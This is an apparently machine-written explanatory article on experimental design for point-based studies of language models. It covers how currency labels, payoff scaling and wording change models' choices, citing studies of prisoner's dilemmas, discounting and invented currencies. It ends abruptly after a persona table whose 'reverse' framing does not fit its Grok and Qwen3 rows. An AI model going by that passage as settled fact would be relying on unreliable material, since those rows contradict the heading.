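# Currency labels, number size and anchoring in point-based experiments on language models

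## What a change of units should leave unchanged

A point-based experiment studies a language model's choices by having the model earn, keep or spend some unit, such as points, coins, credits or dollars. Researchers took the method from experimental economics, where volunteers trade in tokens, and they use it to estimate how a model weighs risk against safety or its own payoff against somebody else's. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), for instance, Chen, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between two commodities at 25 different sets of prices. They did this in four settings: two risky assets, rewards today or in a month, payments to oneself or to a stranger, and meat or tomatoes.

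Anyone who designs a point-based experiment has to choose a unit, a starting budget (the model's endowment), prices and rewards. They also have to choose the unit's name, or currency label, and the size of the amounts. The research question rarely determines whether the endowment should be 10 coins or 1,000 credits. But if the model's choices depend on which of these the experimenter used, the results mix the model's preferences with the experimenter's wording.

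Relabeling and rescaling make the problem testable. Relabeling changes the currency label and keeps every number and rule the same. Rescaling multiplies every amount in the point system by the same positive number, the scale factor λ. Choices show invariance when they stay the same under a change that leaves the decision problem the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, gave the classic statement of this principle, which is that different representations of one choice problem should yield the same preference. They considered it so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it, but people violate it. Among respondents who saw the results of two lung cancer treatments as survival rates, 18% preferred radiation to surgery. The share was much larger among those who saw the same results as death rates. The effect was as strong among experienced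 physicians as among patients.

In the cancer example, anyone can check that 90 survivors in 100 means 10 deaths. With a point system, checking that the problem has stayed the same takes some arithmetic, and sometimes the problem has changed.

### Budgets and prices

Suppose a model has 100 points and may buy two kinds of task. Writing a poem costs 20 points and sorting a list costs 5. The model can afford five poems, twenty lists, or a mixture such as three poems and eight lists (60 + 40 = 100). It can afford 66 combinations in total, including those that leave some points unspent.

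If the budget and both prices are multiplied by 10, the model has 1,000 points, a poem costs 200 and a list costs 50. Three poems and eight lists cost 600 + 400 = 1,000 points, which is still exactly the budget. Five poems and one list cost 105 points before the change and 1,050 after it, which is over budget in both cases. The same 66 bundles remain affordable, and a poem still costs as much as four lists.

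The general rule is

x(λp, λm) = x(p, m) for every λ > 0.

Here p is the list of prices, m is the budget, and x(p, m) is the bundle that the chooser likes best among those it can afford (or the set of best bundles, if several tie). A bundle q is affordable when p · q ≤ m, where p · q is its total cost (each price times the quantity bought, added up). Multiplying both sides by λ gives λp · q ≤ λm, which holds for exactly the same bundles, so a chooser with the same tastes has the same favourite. *Consumer Theory* (Levin and Milgrom, 2004) proves the rule this way and adds that demand is the same in dollars, rupees, euros or yuan. The result does not require divisible goods, so it also covers goods sold only whole, such as poems. The formula does not include the unit's name, so relabeling the unit does not change what this kind of chooser picks either.

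Rescaling has to include literally every amount. If the budget rises to 1,000 and the prices stay the same, the model is ten times richer. A fee, a spending cap or the threshold for a discount that begins at 50 points must be rescaled too. Levin and Milgrom mention a further complication, which is that a buyer may take a high price as a sign of quality. The rule does not cover a model that uses the number in this way, for example by inferring that "200 points" indicates a more demanding poem than "20 points".

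Chen and colleagues ran a similar test. They changed the price information from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", which left every budget set unchanged. GPT-3.5's rationality score, which measures how closely a group of choices fits the pursuit of one stable goal, dropped significantly. That model is now several generations old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models, but the result shows that a model's behaviour can change even when its options stay the same.

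### Games and lotteries

In many experiments there is no shop, and the model instead chooses between gambles or plays against another player, with points as payoffs. The corresponding rule for these designs concerns utilities, numbers that represent how much an agent wants each outcome. In the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by probability.

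An agent choosing between a sure utility of 40 and a coin flip for 100 or nothing prefers the flip, which is worth 50 on average. Multiplying these utilities by 10 makes the comparison 400 against 500, so the agent still prefers the flip. Any positive constant scales every average equally and leaves their order unchanged. In a game, a player's best reply is the strategy with the highest expected utility given what the others do, and a Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the rest. Because rescaling doesn't change how each player's strategies rank, it doesn't change the best replies or the equilibria.

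Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, illustrates the rule with a player whose dollar payoffs grow fivefold, and then proves a converse. If a change made to each player's payoffs outcome by outcome preserves best replies in every possible game, it must multiply each player's utilities by a positive constant, and it may also add amounts that depend only on what the other players do. Other changes can alter best replies. Capping payoffs at 60, for example, leaves the sure 40 alone but reduces the coin flip to an average of 30, which reverses the preference.

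However, an experimenter can multiply only the numbers in a prompt, not a model's utilities. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had models play a prisoner's dilemma at ten payoff scales. They explain that for multiplying the numbers to be equivalent to multiplying the utilities, the stated payoffs must be the agent's whole utility, and the agent's choices must not depend on how the numbers are written.

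The requirement that the whole utility scale with λ is hard to meet. Han and colleagues' prompts present the payoffs as penalties in a criminal interrogation and instruct each model that it is cooperative or selfish. Neither the story nor the instruction grows with λ. Among human players, wording can change behaviour even when the money stays fixed. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, review much of the evidence for this, including a prisoner's dilemma in which people cooperated at different rates when the options were labelled "I cooperate" and "I cheat" than when they were labelled "A" and "B".

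Utility may also not be proportional to points. An agent that can use only the first 60 points is right to take a sure 40 over a coin flip for 100, because the flip is worth 30 to it. If the amounts offered are divided by 10, the same agent is right to take the flip, which is now worth 5, over the sure 4.

The requirement about numerals is unusual in a different way. It is hardly necessary in economic theory, which deals with quantities regardless of how they are written. But a language model receives text, in which 0.5, 5 and 5,000 are different strings of characters, and it may not treat them as multiples of one another.

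### What the points are for

Whether a rescaling is neutral depends, then, on what the points do for the chooser. Three cases cover most designs.

In **case (a)**, points only buy things inside the environment, as in the shop with poems and lists if leftover points are worth nothing at the end. Rescaling all prices and point amounts together is neutral here by the budget rule. The same holds for gambles over points, because Levin and Milgrom show that the best utility obtainable from a budget also stays the same when prices and budget change in proportion. Suppose the agent with a use for only 60 points wants three poems at 20 points each. A sure 40 points buys two poems, while the coin flip buys three or none, an average of one and a half. Dividing every amount by 10 lowers the price of a poem to 2 points, so the sure 4 points still buys two poems and the flip still averages one and a half.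 The reversal no longer occurs because the prices are rescaled along with the prizes.

An experimenter can easily assign a design to case (a) by mistake. If the prompt doesn't say that the points have no further use, a model may treat a high final balance as success in itself.

**Case (b): points are themselves the goal, and the model trades them against something that nobody counts in points.** Experiments that price conversation topics or stated pain in points have this structure. A simple formula describes the trade:

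value = g + a × points.

The term g is the value of an option apart from its points, and a is the value of one point on the same scale. Suppose a = 1 and a model can discuss either a topic it favours (g = 30) for 10 points or a dull one (g = 0) for 30 points.

| | Favoured topic | Dull topic | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 30 + 10 = 40 | 0 + 30 = 30 | favoured |
| Points × 10 | 30 + 100 = 130 | 0 + 300 = 300 | dull |

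The model's choice flips, but it is still consistent. The model values the favoured topic at g = 30 points. Choosing that topic initially means giving up 20 points of reward, and after the change it means giving up 200. The choice flips at λ = 1.5, where both options are worth 45 points. Rescaling the points without rescaling g changed the problem.

The change would be neutral if a fell to 0.1 at the same time, as when someone restates a price list in a coin worth a tenth as much. The values would then be 40 and 30 again. But a prompt that only prints larger numbers does not determine a. If a model still chooses the favoured topic at ten times the points, it may care a great deal about the topic or it may have taken each point to be worth less, and the choice alone does not show which. An experimenter also has to know what a point was worth before attributing a flip to money illusion, a response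 to the written amount where only its purchasing power should count.

Economists long ago encountered the term g in experiments with human volunteers. In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, Smith (1980) assumes that people given a costless choice between more and less of a reward take more, but adds that they also attach their own costs and values to thinking, trading and what others receive. He advises making the reward large relative to the complexity of the task. In the formula, this means raising a × points until g hardly matters, so the advice relies on rescaling not being neutral in case (b). Smith allows that make-believe profits can motivate people as a game does, but expects such results to vary more with the experimenter, the subjects and the task. Unpaid points in a prompt resemble make-believe profits much more than wages.

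**In case (c), points convert into money.** The value of a payoff then depends on the exchange rate as well as the number of points, and rates differ widely between laboratories. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) paid participants 1 dollar for every 125 points, so 70 points were worth 56 cents. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) paid £1.50 per point, so 70 points would have been worth £105. Rescaling is neutral in this case if the value of a point falls by the same factor as the payoffs rise. For example, at 1,250 points to the dollar, 700 points are again worth 56 cents.

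A design can let participants both spend tokens within the experiment and convert them into money. In *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (2026), participants earned a token for each slider they positioned correctly. They could spend tokens on "decals", which had no monetary value, at one token each, and the experimenters redeemed unspent tokens at £0.50 each. If both the tokens per slider and the price of a decal were doubled, one slider would still earn enough for one decal. At the old redemption rate, though, a decal would cost £1 in forgone cash instead of £0.50, so anyone who weighs decals against cash would have a reason to buy fewer. To restore the original problem, the redemption rate must also be halved, to £0.25.

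In an experiment on a language model, the exchange rate may be only a sentence in the prompt, with no payment behind it. But it is still part of the stated problem and has to change with the other amounts. A currency label can also imply an exchange rate that the prompt doesn't state. Unlike "100 points", "100 dollars" has a familiar value outside the experiment, so a relabeling intended as case (a) can become case (c).

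### Why a predicted effect of zero is useful

Researchers vary prompts in many other ways, such as paraphrasing them, reordering them or adding a persona. Software engineers call the general technique metamorphic testing. As *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes it, the tester compares a system's outputs across related inputs and so does not need a correct answer for each one. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to language-model agents with seven changes that should preserve the answer and one control change that should not. It defines perfect invariance as invariance on every problem in the set.

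It is hard to tell whether a variation left the problem unchanged. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual inspection of 967 apparent violations, of which only 62% on average were true faults. Some tasks have several right answers. David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", so a model that gives one answer to the original prompt and the other to its variant is correct both times.

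Rescaling in case (a) avoids most of this ambiguity, because algebra shows whether the two problems are the same. Han and colleagues make this point about payoffs in games. A new persona or phrasing could give a model a legitimate reason to act differently, so nobody can say how large the effect should be. In theory, a positive rescaling should have no effect. If the model's choices clearly change, at least one of the assumptions behind that prediction is wrong, though the result does not identify which.

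Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, explains that as experiments become more precise, a theory that predicts only the direction of a difference becomes easier to confirm, while one that predicts an exact value becomes harder to confirm. Almost any two groups differ a little, so a precise enough study will find some difference, and even a worthless theory will be right about its direction about half the time. Greater precision also reveals smaller errors in an exact prediction, such as invariance, and so tests it more strictly.

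Meehl also warns that differences of exactly zero hardly ever occur in behavioural data. Across 45 miscellaneous variables recorded for more than 55,000 Minnesota school-leavers, from birth order to an interest in woodworking, 91% of the pairs were significantly related. An experimenter can sample a language model as many times as the budget allows, so even a trivial effect of λ will probably pass a significance test at some sample size. It is therefore better to decide beforehand how large a shift in choices would matter, and to report the size of the shift along with the test.

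General tests of rationality can miss an effect of number size, so the same choice must also be compared directly at both scales. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes checking models against the axioms of choice theory, which likewise needs no outside answer key, and warns that coherent choices can still serve a terrible objective. A chooser violates one of these axioms if it reveals, directly or through a chain of choices, that it likes one bundle at least as much as another, and then picks the other when the first was strictly cheaper. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5's average scores for compliance with this axiom were above 0.997 out of 1 with Chen and colleagues' original wording. But suppose a model with 100 points buys three poems and eight lists, and with 1,000 points, at ten times the prices, buys five poems and no lists. Both bundles use up the whole budget, and a chooser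 who liked them equally could have picked either, so the switch doesn't violate the axiom. If the model makes that switch every time the numbers grow, only the direct comparison will reveal it.

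## Choosing the name of the unit

Language models learn from text in which people use "dollars" and "points" for different purposes. Some of those associations may affect a model's choices in an experiment, even when the rules make the two units equivalent and the label should, in theory, make no difference.

The associations in this table are hypotheses.

| Label | Possible association | Possible effect on choices |
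|---|---|---|
| dollars | wages, prices, savings | The model considers whether a payment is fair, or saves money that it could usefully spend |
| points | games, sport, exams | The model tries to finish with a high balance, even if leftover points are worth nothing |
| credits | access to a service, quotas | The model treats its endowment as an allowance to use up |
| tokens | casino and arcade pieces, or the pieces of text that language models process | The model thinks of gambling, or takes its endowment for a limit on the length of its answer |
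| an invented word | few | The model relies on whatever the prompt tells it about the unit |

In the formula value = g + a × points, a label could change either a, the value of one unit, or g, the value of an option apart from the units. Suppose a model will give up as many as 30 points to discuss philosophy instead of a dull topic, and 10 points to discuss gardening. If a dollar is worth two points to the model, it will give up 15 dollars and 5 dollars, so philosophy is still worth three times as much as gardening. But the word "dollars" might also make the conversation seem like paid work, where gardening advice is more useful than philosophy, and the amounts might then be 12 and 10 dollars. An experimenter can tell these effects apart by measuring the amounts for at least two options under each label, because a change in a multiplies every amount by the same factor, while a change in g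 alters their ratio.

### Wording effects when payoffs stay the same

*Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2024) reviews further experiments with people in which only the words differed. People cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "community game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street game". In the dictator game, where one person divides a sum with a stranger who has no say, people were less generous when the instructions called the generous act "boost" instead of "donate". When other participants chose between an equal division and a larger but unequal total, they leaned towards equality if the labels were "more fair" and "less fair", and towards the larger total if the labels were "less generous" and "more generous".

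Economists usually explain generosity with outcome-based preferences, in which a person's utility depends on how much each player receives. Under such preferences, "boost" and "donate" have the same value if they move the same money. The review argues for language-based preferences, where utility also depends on how the instructions describe an action. To test this, the reviewers collected 61 sets of dictator game instructions from 12 articles and had GPT-4 rate how positive each action sounded on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings helped explain how much people gave, beyond what the payoffs explained.

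People seem to respond to wording partly because they infer from it which norm applies. The earlier review by Capraro and colleagues describes an ultimatum game, in which a responder can turn down a proposed split and leave both players with nothing. Responders did this more often when the instructions called it "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff", and the difference followed their views of what was morally right. Two studies in the same review found another wording effect, with dictators more generous when the money started with the recipient and the dictator could take some of it, but four others did not reproduce the result.

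Language models respond to this sort of framing too. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares a business setting with one where friends share something, across three models and four games with fixed payoffs. The friendly setting raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points. This estimate comes from reconstructed published rates, not new runs, and already includes a deliberate 30% reduction in the models' sensitivity.

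However, all of these experiments changed the name of an action, a game or a setting, not the name of the currency. "Donate" and "cheat" express a moral judgement, which "coins" and "points" hardly do, so a currency label probably has a weaker effect. Even recent robustness checks tend not to vary the currency label. For example, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) varies the persona format, the game's framing and the record of past rounds in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but not the unit.

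### Experiments that swapped the unit

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, changed the unit while keeping the payoffs fixed. They had GPT-4 play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation paid each player 8 and mutual defection paid each 5. A player who defected against a cooperator got 10, and the cooperator got 0. GPT-4's opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. The researchers expressed the payoffs in points, dollars or coins, and also varied the order of the options and the letters that stood for them. GPT-4 rarely cooperated after the first round. The rate of joint cooperation was at most 0.1 in every combination except two, both of which used coins.

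In the other game, the Battle of the Sexes, two players earn something only if they pick the same option, but each prefers a different one. GPT-4 received 10 when both picked its preferred option and 7 when both picked the other. Its partner alternated between the two options. GPT-4 picked its preferred option every time under all three labels, so it matched its partner in half the rounds.

Akata and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's stubbornness depended on the particular prompt, and these results suggest that it mostly did not. The results are a weaker test of labels, because a model that makes the same choice in nearly every round leaves little room for a label to have a visible effect. The two exceptions with coins may be a real label effect or an accident of particular prompts. Repeating the same prompt would not show which, because the researchers ran the model at temperature 0, a setting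 at which it nearly always gives its most probable answer.

The name of the unit could matter more in a study of patience. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, asked GPT-4 to choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number of tokens later. They chose "tokens" so they could use the same unit in 22 languages. To check that the word itself wasn't causing odd behaviour, they also ran the English version in US dollars and the Danish version in kroner. From the choices they estimated a yearly discount rate δ, where a reward r due in a year is worth r/(1 + δ) today. The estimate was 1.19 for dollars and 1.29 for kroner, so GPT-4 valued a dollar due in a year at about 46 cents. In comparable studies with people, the rates were between 0.04 and 0.30 for dollars and between 0.25 and 0.28 for kroner. GPT-4's rates in tokens were also above 1 in every language when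 it answered without explaining its reasoning. GPT-4 was therefore far less patient than people under all three labels.

The size of the discount rate may be less robust. For tokens, Goli and Singh report pooled 95% intervals of 1.95 to 2.21 for a group of 12 languages that includes English, and 1.72 to 1.95 for a group of 10 that includes Danish. The estimates for dollars and kroner are well below these, which would mean that GPT-4 discounts money less steeply than tokens. But the languages differed a great deal, so a pooled figure is a poor estimate for English or Danish alone. A clean test would compare tokens with dollars, both in English.

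"Tokens" may not have been neutral in every language either. The researchers translated GPT-4's explanations of its choices into English, and "chip" was among the twenty most prominent word stems in the explanations concerned with risk. Translation is a likely source, because in several languages the usual word for a token also means a gambling chip.

Real currencies pose another difficulty, because changing the currency while keeping the numbers fixed changes the real prices. A hotel room at 800 US dollars is almost eight times as expensive as one at 800 Hong Kong dollars. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) deals with this by converting the prices. It uses 240 choices between hotel rooms to estimate how much models would pay for features such as a harbour view, first in Hong Kong dollars and then in US dollars. Willingness to pay stayed broadly similar. The conversion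 changed both the label and the size of the numbers, so two opposite effects could have cancelled out, but the result is mildly reassuring about both. The description of the goods mattered much more. Cutting a clause about breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the hotel club reduced the amount that Llama 3.3 70B would pay for access from 1,874 to 864 Hong Kong dollars. Part of that fall was reasonable, since the clause described what the club offered.

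Most current models may be harder to influence with wording. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing. They tried 37 rewrites of the prompt and 31 added sentences that should make no difference. For each version they estimated the certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that a model finds as good as the gamble. With the most variable fifth of the versions left out, the certainty equivalent moved by less than 0.01 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, but by about 0.9 tokens for Claude Opus 5.

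Mikaelson and colleagues also varied the kind of payoff, from money and game tokens to GPU cores (computing hardware). They describe many recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as surprisingly insensitive to this change, and attribute the newer models' stability to their tendency to calculate expected value. A model that makes the same choices for dollars and GPU cores is unlikely to choose differently when a gamble pays in points rather than coins.

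A label could matter more when a model spends its endowment on conversation topics or kinds of task than when it gambles in a single unit, because only the gamble has an expected value to calculate. No published experiment with such choices seems to have changed the unit's name while holding the numbers fixed, so anyone who runs one would need to test the label as part of the study.

### Tenits and Tanas

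An invented currency should avoid most associations from training, but it can acquire new ones from the prompt. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that a country had two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, with an exchange rate of 1:1, but that people treated them differently, preferring, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas or 407 Tenits to 413 Tanas. The other condition swapped the two names. Each model completed 100 separate runs per condition.

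The models then chose between a lottery and a safe amount. The lottery paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability, and the safe amount was 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency. At the stated exchange rate, the lottery is worth 10 either way. Choosing a safe 10 loses nothing, a safe 8 loses a fifth of the value and a safe 5 loses half. Every safe amount appeared once in each currency, so a general preference for certainty would affect both versions equally.

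The models took the safe amount more often when it came in the currency that people reportedly preferred. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations (d = 0.61), slightly above the 0.5 that researchers conventionally call a medium effect. When the safe amount was 10, the models took it in the preferred currency but not in the other in 37.5% of runs. When it was 5, and following the human preference halved the expected value, they did so in 17.0% of runs. The two models did not differ significantly.

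Following other people's preference is defensible when it gives up nothing, and Yechiam and Tarabeih accept that a model might suppose people had some unknown reason for that preference. It is much harder to defend when the safe option is 5 units. The lottery's average prize is 5 Tenits plus 5 Tanas, which is worth more than a sure 5 Tenits if Tanas have any value. A model would have a good reason to choose the safe 5 only if it were risk-averse and treated Tanas as almost worthless, but the prompt describes the currencies as equal.

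Their second study reversed the amounts. People reportedly preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, and 413 Tenits to 407 Tanas. Anyone who knows the exchange rate would choose the larger amount, so these choices don't imply a preference for either currency. The models favoured the chosen currency anyway (d = 0.72), and GPT-4o's written answers treated the choices as evidence of a preference in every run. The paper gives the first study's effect as 0.82 instead of 0.61 when it compares the two studies, so the figures are a poor basis for deciding which effect was larger.

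The prompt's wording may explain part of the second result. It still introduced the choices by stating that people "tend to treat them differently" and "were found to prefer" the larger amount. A model's conclusion that people liked Tenits was a faulty inference from the numbers, but it was also based on a literal reading of that sentence.

These studies show that a model can pick up a preference between two meaningless names from a few lines of text. They don't show whether training gives "dollars" or "points" a similar effect, because the researchers put the association in the prompt just before the choice. The models also saw both currencies side by side, while each run of a relabeled experiment contains only one. Both models date from 2024, and a current model that calculates expected value might well reject the safe 5. With a safe 10, the options have equal expected value, and even a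 careful model could use the reported preference to break the tie.

### Refusals to accept payment

A label can also affect whether a model answers at all. Goli and Singh's prompt asked the model to assume it was a survey participant "paid in tokens", and the model sometimes declined. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) quotes a reply in which the model said it could not "participate in surveys nor accept tokens as payment". The model objected to being a survey participant as well as to the payment, so the word "tokens" may not have been the cause. Goli and Singh prevented such replies by writing the model's agreement into the conversation history before the first question. Their results therefore describe what the model chooses once it has agreed to take part.

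Refusals can make a currency label seem to change a model's preference when it doesn't. Suppose that 100 runs with points give 50 safe choices and 50 risky ones, while 100 runs with dollars give 30 safe choices, 50 risky ones and 20 refusals. If the experimenter discards the refusals, the safe share appears to fall from 50% to 37.5%. But if all 20 refusing runs would have chosen the safe option, the preference hasn't changed. Depending on what those runs would have chosen, the safe share with dollars could be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

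Wang and colleagues recommend always reporting the proportion of invalid answers, which only 4 of the 12 published studies they reviewed did. In their own budget experiments, four models divided 100 points between two accounts or two people. Three always gave valid answers, and the fourth failed to do so in only one simulation. Newer models are not always more willing to answer, since Mikaelson and colleagues report very high refusal rates for Claude Opus 5.5 in their gambles. These refusals may have more to do with the risks than with the unit.

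The simplest precaution is to leave payment out of the prompt. "You have 100 points to spend" gives a model an endowment without offering to pay it. Wang and colleagues found that removing hypothetical incentives did not substantially change how rational the models' choices were. They still advise keeping the usual payment rules when comparing models with human experiments. Studies that do so should report the refusal rate under each label alongside the results.

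### Which label to use

A familiar currency is the right choice when the research question is about money. A study of how a purchasing agent will spend a company's budget should use dollars, because any associations dollars have with thrift or fair prices will also be present when the agent is at work. A comparison with people who made their choices in dollars should use dollars too. When prices are in a familiar currency, they have to be realistic, and if points convert into dollars, the prompt has to state the rate.

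An invented word suits an experiment in which the unit only buys things inside the environment. The prompt then has to explain how the model gets the unit, what the unit buys and what happens to any left over. It should not include an example in which somebody happily picks one of the options, since the Tenits and Tanas results suggest that a model may copy the choice. The word should also not resemble a number in the task. "Tenit" begins with "ten", and the experiment had prizes of 10, although Yechiam and Tarabeih guarded against this by swapping the two names. Using two invented words in separate runs gives similar protection.

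"Points" is a reasonable default for comparison with earlier work, provided the prompt states that leftover points are worth nothing. "Tokens" is harder to recommend, except when replicating a study that used it, because the word also refers to the units of text that language models process.

Whatever its main label, the experiment should include at least three labels, such as "points", "dollars" and an invented word. Each label has to appear with every combination of the other conditions. Three labels, two sizes of number and two orders of the options make 12 versions of the prompt, and 50 runs of each make 600 runs, or 200 per label. If about half the runs choose a given option, the difference between two labels has a standard error of 5 percentage points. This design will usually detect a difference of 15 percentage points and usually miss one of 5. A full rerun of a study adds further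 conditions.

Testing every label with every number size matters because a label may have an effect only at some sizes. For example, 5,000 dollars is an absurd price for a poem, but 5,000 points might not be. If an experimenter used dollars only with small numbers and points only with large ones, they could not tell whether the label or the number size had changed the choices. Each run also needs a fresh conversation so that the model never compares labels, and the new label has to replace the old one everywhere, including in balance displays and error messages.

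The experimenter can then check whether the finding holds across labels. Suppose a model pays 30 points for philosophy and 10 for gardening, 15 and 5 when the unit is dollars, and 24 and 8 when the unit has an invented name. The prices change with the label, but the model values philosophy at three times gardening in every case. The experimenter can report that ratio as a result about the model, but should give each price only with the label that produced it.

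## Choosing the size of the numbers

After naming the unit, an experimenter must decide whether a poem should cost 0.2, 20 or 2,000 of it. In theory, the choice makes no difference as long as every amount is multiplied by the same factor. Han and colleagues tested this most directly, by running a prisoner's dilemma at ten payoff scales. All five of their models cooperated more at some scales than at others. Cooperation changed most when the numbers were small, and usually changed little between tens and thousands.

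### A prisoner's dilemma at ten scales

In the game, two copies of a model play suspects in a criminal interrogation. In each of ten rounds, they choose Option A or Option B at the same time, with instructions to minimise their own total penalties. Option A (defecting) gives a player a lower penalty whatever the other does, but both players get lower penalties if they both choose Option B (cooperating) than if they both choose A.

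The original penalties are 0, 2, 6 and 10. This table shows them with three of their rescaled versions, all written without commas, as in the prompts.

| Outcome for a player | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 10 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects while the other cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 0.2 | 20 | 2000 |
| Both defect | 6 | 0.6 | 60 | 6000 |
| Cooperates while the other defects | 10 | 1 | 100 | 10000 |

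The other scale factors were 0.01, 0.25, 0.5, 2, 5 and 100. Zero stays zero under any of them, so only three of the four numbers change.

The five models were Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B-A22B, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and each played only against itself. The prompts were in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic. One line assigned each agent a cooperative or selfish persona, which made four ordered pairings. With ten games per combination, there were 5 × 10 × 5 × 4 × 10 = 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

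The models wrote out almost no reasoning. One model produced about 80,000 tokens of output text for 40,000 decisions, or about two tokens per decision, which is enough to name an option and little else.

The next table gives each model's cooperation rate, the share of its decisions that were cooperative, at seven of the ten scales. The range is the difference between a model's highest and lowest rates across all ten scales.

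| Model | λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.274 | 0.440 | 0.815 | 0.809 | 0.877 | 0.654 | 0.865 | 0.636 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.438 | 0.540 | 0.644 | 0.576 | 0.633 | 0.663 | 0.653 | 0.243 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.792 | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.774 | 0.754 | 0.734 | 0.682 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 0.476 | 0.494 | 0.455 | 0.416 | 0.422 | 0.399 | 0.411 | 0.095 |
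| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.407 | 0.379 | 0.371 | 0.452 | 0.435 | 0.407 | 0.401 | 0.081 |

Grok's rate ran from 0.274 at the smallest scale to 0.910 at λ = 2. Averages at ten scales would differ a little by chance, so Han and colleagues tested whether each model's range was larger than chance would produce. They shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and recalculated the range after each shuffle. For four models, no shuffle produced a range as large as the real one (p = 0.0005, the lowest value that 2,000 shuffles allow). For Claude, only a handful did (p = 0.0025). Claude's true range is probably smaller than the measured 0.081, though, because ten averages as noisy as Claude's would differ by around 0.05 by chance alone.

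Part of the effect appeared on the first move, before the players had any history to react to. Grok's cooperation varied by 0.762 across the scales on that move, compared with 0.622 over the other nine rounds. Qwen3 was the only one of the five models whose cooperation varied less on the first move (0.050) than later (0.105). First-move averages are based on fewer decisions, which inflates their ranges, but some models clearly responded to the printed penalties from the start.

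The pattern of play changed too. The researchers compared each player's ten moves with four simple rules, including constant defection and tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The share of Grok's sequences that most resembled constant defection fell from 66.5% at λ = 0.01 to 8.8% at λ = 1,000. Each label shows only which rule a sequence most resembled, and about 95% of the sequences labelled tit-for-tat did not fit any of the four rules exactly.

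### Fractions, tens and thousands

When λ rose from 10, where penalties go up to 100, to 1,000, where they go up to 10,000, the rates for four of the models changed by less than 0.04. Gemini's rate fell by 0.072. That may be a real effect, but when the researchers repeated four of Gemini's other conditions unchanged, the rate in one of them shifted by 0.038.

Grok cooperated at similar rates at λ = 10 and λ = 1,000, but at λ = 100 its rate was 0.654, more than 0.2 lower than at either of those sizes. Its overall rates and persona results together imply that most of the drop came from agents with the cooperative persona, whose rate fell from about 0.77 at λ = 10 to 0.40 at λ = 100. The rate for agents with the selfish persona fell only from 0.98 to 0.91. There is no obvious reason for the dip, and a study that tested just two sizes could easily have missed it.

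All five models varied more across the five scales from 0.01 to 1 than across the six scales from 1 to 1,000, with ranges 1.6 to 2.8 times as large. Grok's ranges were 0.541 and 0.256, and Claude's were 0.081 and 0.051.

Cooperation didn't change in the same direction in all five models, so an average would hide much of the effect. As λ fell from 1 to 0.01, cooperation fell by 0.535 in Grok, 0.138 in GPT and 0.045 in Claude, but rose by 0.060 in Qwen3. In Gemini, it rose to 0.872 at λ = 0.25, fell to 0.694 at λ = 0.1, and ended only 0.018 above its starting level.

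Decimal points can't be the whole explanation. At λ = 0.25 the penalties are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and Grok cooperated as often as it did with the original whole numbers. At λ = 0.5 the penalties are 1, 3 and 5, all whole numbers, but its cooperation rate was only 0.630. Grok's lowest rates came at λ = 0.1 and 0.01, where no penalty is greater than 1.

### Personas that work in reverse

The personas also had an unexpected effect at those two scales. This table gives the cooperation rate of agents told "You are cooperative" minus that of agents told "You are selfish".

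| Model | λ = 0.01 and 0.1 | λ = 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.222 | +0.207 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −0.456 | +0.224 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −0.135 | +0.018 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.441 | −0.303 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −0.911 | −0.679 |

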